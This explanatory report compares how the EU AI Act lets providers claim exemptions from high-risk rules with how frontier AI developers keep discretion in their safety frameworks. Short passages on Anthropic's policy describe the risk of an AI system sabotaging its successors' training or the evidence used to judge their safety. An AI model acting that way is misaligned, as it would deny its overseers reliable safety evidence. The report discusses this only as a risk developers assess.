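Adding the ranking also ends the field-sorting function's exemption, even though nobody has changed that function's code. The Commission treats several AI components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. In the third version, the ranking model works from the fields that the first version created.

This rule prevents a company from splitting a high-risk tool into harmless-looking parts and exempting each one. A function can remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed into the assessment of individual cases. The company could keep selling the field-sorting tool as a separate product. But if an employer connects it to another company's ranking tool, the fields would feed a high-risk decision, perhaps without the first company knowing. The draft is unclear about who would be responsible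 for reclassifying the field-sorting tool.

### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have required a provider to notify a national authority if it believed its system posed no significant risk. The authority would then have had three months to object.

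The Council and Parliament negotiated the final text in the autumn of 2023 and reached a political agreement that December. They adopted the four conditions and dropped the three-month review. Parliament's version would also have let companies make the first assessment, but an outside reviewer would have received every claim and had three months to reject it.

As in the US, the argument for an exemption is that a list that applied automatically would burden harmless tools. The European Commission's examples of such tools include a system that schedules job interviews and another that emails applicants a personalised acknowledgement of their application.

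Legislators could have handled some of these cases with a more precise list. The Commission already considers several tools to be outside Annex III, including one that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements and one that monitors an employer's reputation online. A more precise list would probably still have needed some exceptions.

Critics objected mainly to letting developers classify their own systems. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called on legislators to restore the original proposal. They argued that companies would have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, and that companies that classified them honestly would be at a disadvantage. That October, the Parliament's own legal service advised that leaving the classification to developers would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the law's aim of addressing the harm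 from high-risk systems.

In its draft, the Commission partly answers the objection about uncertainty by interpreting the conditions narrowly and giving dozens of examples. A company that sells ranking software can hardly claim to be confused. But the examples came almost two and a half years after the political agreement, and they still leave doubt about something as ordinary as a searchable CV database. Under the draft, a company still gains from concluding that its own system is exempt. How serious that problem is depends on how likely an authority is to find and punish a wrong classification.

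### How many systems are high-risk?

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested the proposed rules on 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

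The two figures are not directly comparable, because appliedAI did not draw a random sample of all AI systems in Europe. The more useful result is that people who had studied the rules, and had no need to reach a particular answer, could not classify 40% of the systems. Employment was one of the areas with many unclear cases. A company classifying its own system faces the same difficulty, and also has a financial reason to conclude that the system is not high-risk.

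Both estimates predate the final Article 6(3), so they do not show how many providers will claim its exemption. The exemption should lower the share of high-risk systems, but it also gives companies four more conditions to interpret. The registrations that companies must file once the duties apply should give a better count of how many claim it.

### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The four conditions in Article 6(3) do not apply to these systems. The EU instead narrowed this category through an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026.

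The regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), inserts three paragraphs into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI that companies use solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control, if those purposes are unrelated to safety. Paragraph 1b cancels that exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is in a product that needs an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

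The new paragraphs also affect Annex III, which lists safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. If a waterworks uses AI to save electricity by adjusting pump speed, paragraph 1a would normally exclude that system from the safety components because it optimises performance. Paragraph 1b would still make it a safety component if a malfunction could let untreated water into the supply.

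The outcome is less clear if a malfunction could destroy only the pumps. The Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. The waterworks' supplier could therefore argue that paragraph 1a excludes the system and that no other provision brings it back in.

The supplier makes this judgement itself, as it would under Article 6(3), but probably leaves less of a record. The duties to document and register an exemption apply to systems with a listed use. If the pump software is not a safety component, its use is not listed, and the supplier has no exemption to register.

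## What checks a company's claim to be exempt in the EU?

A company can start selling an AI system that it claims is exempt without outside approval, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later ask for those reasons, decide that the system is high-risk after all, and in some cases impose a fine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to end registration for exempt systems. The law the EU adopted in July 2026 kept registration but shortened the entry, which no longer has to explain why the system qualifies. Nobody knows yet how well these checks work, because the duties for systems with a listed use do not apply until December 2, 2027.

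An example shows what each check could catch. Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The company wrongly claims the exemption, arguing that the tool only does preparatory work by organising applications before recruiters assess them.

### The written assessment

Article 6(4) of the law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, requires the company to document its assessment before it puts the tool on the market. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adds that the document should describe the tool's intended purpose, explain why its use is on the list, state which condition for exemption applies and why, and explain why the tool does not profile anyone.

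These are all legal arguments. The draft does not require test results or evidence of how customers use the system. Our company could write that recruiters make every decision and that the order of the list is just a convenience. It would have more trouble with profiling, because it would need to explain how a model can score applicants against a job description without evaluating them. A careful lawyer at the company might block the claim for that reason. At this stage only the company's own staff could notice the problem, since nobody else sees the document.

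A company that is unsure can ask the Commission's help desk for the Act or its national authority, but it does not have to.

A company that decides its use is not on the list at all does not have to write an assessment. Similarly, a US agency can avoid its own procedure by simply labelling a tool "not high-impact".

### The database entry

Before the sale, the company must also register itself and the tool in the EU database, under Article 49(2). The main items the entry must contain, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, are the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the condition for exemption, and whether the system is still on the market. The company must keep the entry up to date.

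This is the first point at which an outsider could notice the wrong claim. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check the database. An employer that uses the tool to choose whom to interview would find it registered as preparatory work and might notice the mismatch.

But the employer has little reason to complain, because if the tool were high-risk, the employer would have duties too, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. A competitor that had accepted the high-risk label for its own ranking tool and paid for the safeguards would have a much stronger motive to report the claim.

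Rejected applicants also have a motive, but they may not know that the tool exists. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), organisations that use a high-risk system must tell people if it helps make decisions about them. A false claim to be exempt removes that duty, so applicants lose one way to find out about the tool.

The database may also contain many entries for harmless tools, which anyone looking for false claims would have to search through. Data Protection Report points out that software for reading CVs or scheduling interviews would be exempt under the draft but would still need an entry.

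#### Police and border systems

The public cannot see entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, these go in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also leave out the condition the company relies on to claim exemption, so an official could read what a border tool is for but would have to request the company's file to learn why the company considers it exempt.

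It is hard to see how publishing the legal condition would help a criminal, since it is only a phrase such as "narrow procedural task", though there are good reasons to keep some details of police software secret. The authorities' own section also omits the condition, which is even harder to explain. The US is more open about this. The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory includes its determination on ELITE, the tool that finds addresses for immigration officers, and a short reason for it.

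### Reclassification by an authority

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act for systems on sale there. They can request the written assessment without suspecting a violation. An authority could, for example, pick twenty recruitment tools from the database and request the assessment for each. The Act allows such checks but does not require a particular number.

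Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an exempt system is high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions for exemption and the Commission's guidelines. The authority must use the guidelines even though they do not bind the courts. The evaluation of our ranking tool should be short, because the draft guidelines discuss a very similar one.

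If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must order the company to comply and can set a deadline. The company must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If customers in other countries use the tool, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. A company that does not take adequate action faces provisional measures, which can include removing the tool from the national market.

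The check in Article 80 is much stronger than anything in the US memo, which lets only the agency's own Chief AI Officer reopen a determination. But it depends on somebody first giving the authority a "sufficient reason", which Article 80 does not define.

That reason might come from a body that handles discrimination cases. If several older applicants complained to it about an employer, the body could ask the market surveillance authority for the ranking tool's file. The amended Article 77, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the new regulation, requires the authority to share such documents when the body needs them for its work, and to get them from the company if necessary. The body would still have to find out which software the employer used.

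#### Cases for the AI Office

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, replaces the national authorities as the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure. If the developer of a large language model sold its own ranking tool based on that model, the AI Office would check the company's claim to be exempt, but a national authority would normally do it if a smaller company built the same tool on the developer's model.

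The AI Office can act on complaints, inspect a company's premises, question its staff and order access to the system. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any penalty. If a national authority suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of non-compliance, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

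### The fines

A company is liable to a fine if it misses the authority's deadline to bring its system into compliance. It is also liable if the authority establishes that the company misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements for high-risk AI, even if it then complies on time. Article 80 does not provide for a fine if the company made an honest mistake and corrects it by the deadline.

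The ranking company would say that it made an honest mistake. To show otherwise, the authority would need evidence of the company's purpose, such as an internal email about avoiding the rules. Sales material could also help, if the company promised employers that the tool would find the best candidates but stated in its written assessment that the tool didn't evaluate anyone. The assessment could also help the company, because even a poor argument suggests that somebody considered the question. Unclear rules also make it easier to claim an honest mistake.

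Article 80 leaves the size of fines to Article 99, the Act's general article on penalties. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, including the "small mid-caps" that the 2026 regulation added, the maximum is the lower of the two. Member states write the detailed rules and can also use warnings. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

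These fines may not deter a company that has a half-plausible argument. It can claim the exemption, save the cost of the safeguards, and comply only if an authority objects. But Data Protection Report warns that technical documentation is harder to compile once development is complete, and a company whose customers depend on the tool would not want to withdraw it while it works to comply. Its choice will depend largely on how likely it thinks an authority is to check.

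### The dispute over registration

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have removed the duty to register exempt systems, which the Commission considered a disproportionate burden. Companies would still have had to write the assessment and provide it on request. The Commission described its changes as targeted and said they would make the Act work better in practice.

Industry supported the proposal, and there is a reasonable case for it. An exempt system is supposed to pose no significant risk, so it seems odd to make its developer file an entry in a database for high-risk AI. Without the proposal, a small company that sells an interview scheduler would have to create the entry and keep it current as long as it sold the product. Under the proposal, authorities could still demand the file from any company they had doubts about.

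But the savings would probably have been small, because most of an entry is contact details and facts already in the company's assessment. Companies may care more about the publicity than the paperwork, since customers and competitors can read an entry and question the claim.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, objected to ending registration. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* dates their joint opinion to January 20, 2026. They argued that the change would weaken accountability and give companies an incentive to claim the exemption when they should not.

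I think the authorities had the better argument.

An authority can request a company's file only if it knows that the company has claimed the exemption. Without a register, it would have to find exempt systems through complaints, advertising or its own market research. The companies with the weakest claims would have the least reason to draw attention to themselves.

#### What the EU adopted

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) kept the duty to register exempt systems. The EU adopted it on July 8, and it took effect on July 27. It leaves the registration sentence in Article 6(4) unchanged and does not amend Article 49, which contains the duty to register, or Article 71, which sets up the database. The preamble calls registration of exempt systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

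The regulation shortens the entry by deleting two points from Annex VIII. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* page shows that one point required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the other required a list of the member states where it was available.

| | Original Act (2024) | Commission proposal (2025) | Adopted regulation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
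| Written assessment, available to authorities on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration before sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry names the condition for exemption | Yes, except for police and border systems | No entry | Yes, except for police and border systems |
| Entry summarises the grounds | Yes, except for police and border systems | No entry | No |
| Entry lists the countries | Yes | No entry | No |

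Without the summary, a reader of our ranking tool's entry would see its stated purpose and the words "preparatory task", but no explanation of why that purpose counts as one. The company has to write that explanation for its file anyway, so leaving it out of the database saves little work. But the summaries might not have been very informative. US agencies have to publish their justifications, and some of these only repeat the legal test in a sentence or two.

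The list of countries would have helped an authority find the exempt systems on sale in its territory and decide which other countries to warn about a misclassified system. This is probably a smaller loss, since companies can easily sell software across the whole EU.

### When there will be evidence

The 2026 regulation postponed the Annex III duties to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies use the exemption, and no EU figure to compare with the 110 determinations that US agencies reported for 2025. The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

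It is slightly unclear when companies must start registering. They probably don't have to before December 2027, because the duty covers companies that have reached a conclusion under Article 6(3), which doesn't apply until then. But the regulation postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, and the duty to register is in Article 49, which is in the fifth. On a literal reading, the duty has therefore applied since August 2026. Data Protection Report wrote in May 2026 that registration would be required once the database was available.

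Even after December 2027, the database will leave out many systems. The high-risk duties will not apply to a system that was already on the market by then, unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the date of a model's first sale counts for every copy, so a company that sold one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version afterwards without needing the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

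#### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, but some were late. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" and late technical standards among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. It does not say how many countries were late or how many staff the existing authorities have.

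Once named, an authority will also need people who can check exemptions by reading a company's file, testing the software and recognising when a "preparatory" tool is really ranking candidates. The regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources for its own enforcement work, but it sets no staffing level.

#### What the register could show

Once companies start to register, researchers could divide the number of exempt systems by the total of exempt and high-risk ones to get a rate like the one for US agencies. They could also see which conditions companies rely on most. The rate would be incomplete, because police and border entries are secret and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure go in national registers. It would also miss every company that decided its use was not on the list.

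A high rate could reflect abuse, or it could mean that Annex III covers many harmless tools. To tell which, an authority would have to request a random sample of files and test the systems. The results could change the law, because the Commission must delete a condition for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that deleting it is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

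## What exceptions do AI developers keep for themselves in their safety frameworks?

AI developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, how much remaining risk to accept, and when to rewrite their safety frameworks. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival has a comparable model without such safeguards. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can overrule a company that wrongly claims to be exempt. Safety frameworks create no such authority, although some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic used this discretion in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, but in November it voluntarily delayed training its next model.

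### From a test score to a safeguard

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, is the oldest of the five frameworks compared below. OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May 2026 to address new legal requirements, but said the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on April 8, 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. xAI (2026) issued the latest version of its framework on June 30. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

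Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biological risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI then has to protect the model against theft and, before release, against misuse. The next threshold, Critical, covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At that level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

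OpenAI can hardly test this directly, so it uses automated tests and chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may be High. Reaching that score creates a presumption, much as a listed use does in the US memo. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments, can accept the result or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. The group uses "holistic judgment", so a high score does not settle whether the model is High. If the score is low, the group can stop without seeking more evidence.

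### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

Two developers have applied safeguards before they knew whether a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic first did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make such weapons, but it could no longer rule that out.

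OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

Each company in effect presumed its model was dangerous until it could show otherwise, and each could later decide for itself that it had shown this. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Neither company needs an outsider to agree. Anthropic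 does not seem eager to reverse its decision, since it now plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

These precautions were probably practical because the safeguards were nearly ready. Presuming that a model has crossed a threshold is harder when crossing it requires new work or a halt.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. For any model that crossed it, the company had to identify the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

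This time Anthropic did not presume that Opus 4.6 was over the threshold. It published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. Outsiders could examine the report, which probably addressed many of the same questions as the required work. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the Critical level, the highest threshold in its framework. Such capabilities include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The day after reaching its conclusion, OpenAI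 announced stricter controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Other work on the model could continue.

On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and announced its release. OpenAI had planned to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution in this case, and it told the public within a day. But it also sets the standard for ending the halt, so it can resume work as soon as it decides that its new controls are good enough. In 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but its August post describes the new controls without mentioning a new version.

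### Lower safeguards because of a rival

OpenAI's framework has an exception for marginal risk, meaning the risk that its own model adds to the risk from other developers' models. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and OpenAI must share information to support this claim.

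Suppose a rival releases a model that helps amateurs make pathogens and has no filters. OpenAI could argue that its own filters now prevent little harm, because anyone they stop can use the other model. OpenAI itself judges whether this is true. It might be true if the two models are equally good and equally easy to find. But if OpenAI's model is better, or far more people use it, weaker filters could still enable many more people to make a weapon.

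The third condition stops two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since each would have to keep its standards above the other's. But if every company had this clause, all of them could still lower their standards to slightly above those of the least careful developer, as long as each judged that its own change added little risk.

OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account without meeting any of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". If an unprotected model elsewhere has raised that baseline, the group could find modest safeguards sufficient under its ordinary assessment, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce. OpenAI did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in its August post about Astra, but it could still have taken other companies' models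 into account.

Anthropic now lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should have, but it does not commit to adopting all of them on its own. In an appendix, it does commit to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying if necessary until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match their overall reduction of risk. The appendix also calls for "a significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard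 if the cost is comparable, but Anthropic need not delay anything to do this.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI must keep its required safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it often won't have, so it may proceed when it knows little about them.

The first situation may also be rare. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor a few months behind would probably count as having a similar model "soon". If that competitor has weak safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies, even though this is when two companies are most likely to push each other to rush.

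Anthropic faces an extra check if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

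### Accepting the risk that remains

No safeguard removes all the risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee oversees these decisions.

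OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not say how unlikely the harm must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a little too strong, because OpenAI must still write a report that matches each route to harm with a safeguard and gives evidence that the safeguard works. But two executives could read the same report, disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm is low enough, and both claim to have followed the framework.

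As part of its test, Anthropic explains in each risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust.

This is more candid than a claim to have made the risk acceptable, but it makes the decision harder to challenge. If the chief executive believes a new model will speed up cancer research by years, that benefit could outweigh almost any risk estimate, and the policy includes no method for comparing the two. The people who decide work for a company that earns money from the model, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no part in the decision.

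### Models outside the framework

A developer can also avoid a safeguard when its framework does not cover a particular model or danger. xAI's first draft framework, from February 2025, covered only future models not yet in development, so none of its rules applied to the versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that people were already using (xAI, 2025).

Current frameworks cover more than earlier ones, but their scope still depends on the developer's judgement. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. This includes agents it uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

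OpenAI also requires less for internal use at the High level. A model that is High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external release, but only security controls if it stays inside the company. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs both security controls and safeguards against the model itself going wrong if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model that is High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls.

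Anthropic covers an internal model in its risk reports if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. It always includes models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it finds such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow internal assessment delays publication.

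These limits matter because Anthropic expects sabotage to become a risk first with AI systems that large AI companies use heavily in their own work. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe.

Developers also choose which dangers to cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through its other policies. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research. Meta's framework currently covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

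### Changing the framework

A developer can rewrite a rule in its own framework instead of following it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it does not have to give advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

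Many changes are reasonable, and several added to the company's duties. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

Other changes narrowed a rule shortly before the company needed to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. It argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to bypass the model's filters than steal the model, and that only a few employees might be capable of theft.

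The argument may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to judge. By then Anthropic must have had a good idea of which attacks its security could withstand. If it had kept the old standard and fallen short, it would have needed something like a waiver and had to explain publicly which requirement it was not meeting. The amendment made a waiver unnecessary. The public changelog does preserve the old wording and Anthropic's reasons for the change.

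A small change in a definition can also postpone several duties at once. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the automated AI research threshold at which a model counts as "highly capable". One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The same threshold determines when the two commitments to delay apply and when some risk reports need outside review.

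Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend might continue without speeding up, whereas it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. A few months later, according to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's help. This estimate does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, which concerns AI capabilities overall and uses a different baseline. Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold, under a definition it has revised twice since February.

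Meta published its rewritten framework on the day it unveiled a new model, Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described the framework as more rigorous than the old one and released its safety report for Muse Spark alongside it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta evaluated the model under the updated framework. Because the framework and the model appeared on the same day, outsiders cannot know whether Meta chose the rules before or after it saw the evaluation results, though a developer would naturally want its newest rules to cover its newest model.

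Google DeepMind updated its framework nine days after Meta did. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better overall, partly because of a higher security level. It also calls the new governance section thin and notes that this was the company's first update without a press release. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists every version with its date and says the company will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate".

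In August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework. Because this wording made them optional, the company didn't need an exception to depart from them. By December, xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) was more definite about legal duties and stated that it complied with a California law on AI transparency, but xAI still planned to "continuously review and adjust" the framework.

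OpenAI's and Anthropic's main exceptions compare as follows.

| Exception | Who decides | Test | What the public learns | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds that a model is below a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Test results and "holistic judgment" | Results and reasoning for major releases, with possible redactions | Until a significant change to the model or its use |
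| OpenAI lowers safeguards because of a rival | Leadership, advised by the group | Confirmed lack of safeguards at the rival, and three conditions | That OpenAI has made the change | No limit specified |
| Anthropic proceeds despite remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Benefits justify the risks | Reasons in a risk report, with possible redactions | Reviewed in reports every three to six months |
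| Anthropic proceeds mainly because rivals pose similar risks | The same two, plus the board and the trust | As above, with a comparison of competitors | As above | As above |
| Anthropic amends its policy | Board, after consulting the trust | None specified | New text and a list of changes | Until the next amendment |

Anthropic's regular reports are more frequent than the yearly certification of a US agency's waiver. But the agency cannot rewrite the test for its waiver, while a developer can change both the safeguard and the conditions for waiving it.

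### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with the commitments about competitors described above, regular risk reports, and a public list of safety goals. The company does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress on them openly.

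In its current policy, Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company has reason to do something that is bad for all of them. If one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

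Anthropic admits in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. That is better than breaking a promise in the middle of a crisis, but it also means the public never learned whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment under that pressure.

Some critics objected less to the condition about competitors than to how late Anthropic added it. They recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the earlier commitments as firm, meaning that the company could revise them as it learned more but not abandon them if rivals refused to follow. METR had already suggested wording for such an exception, so a developer could have included one openly.

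Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes its example will draw other companies into what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead also draws them into a race towards superintelligence, and that even the industry's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic, by staying near the front, helps create the pressure it cites as its reason for not stopping.

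### Slowing down by choice

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei said the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

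Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

After readers questioned the February version of its policy, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. A rule tied to a particular threshold might not have produced this delay, because Amodei did not say that any model had crossed one. The company used its discretion to act on a general worry that its safeguards were not good enough.

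But the same people can end the delay whenever they like. Amodei's paragraph on it, quoted in the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" without defining it, so outsiders can't tell in January whether the company has met the standard or just decided to stop waiting.

Readers of the post asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic could settle the matter through METR, which it has invited to review internal data and interview staff. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that outside evaluators with the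 same access as employees are the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

It is also unclear how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious threat to the business.

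### How strong is the case for discretion?

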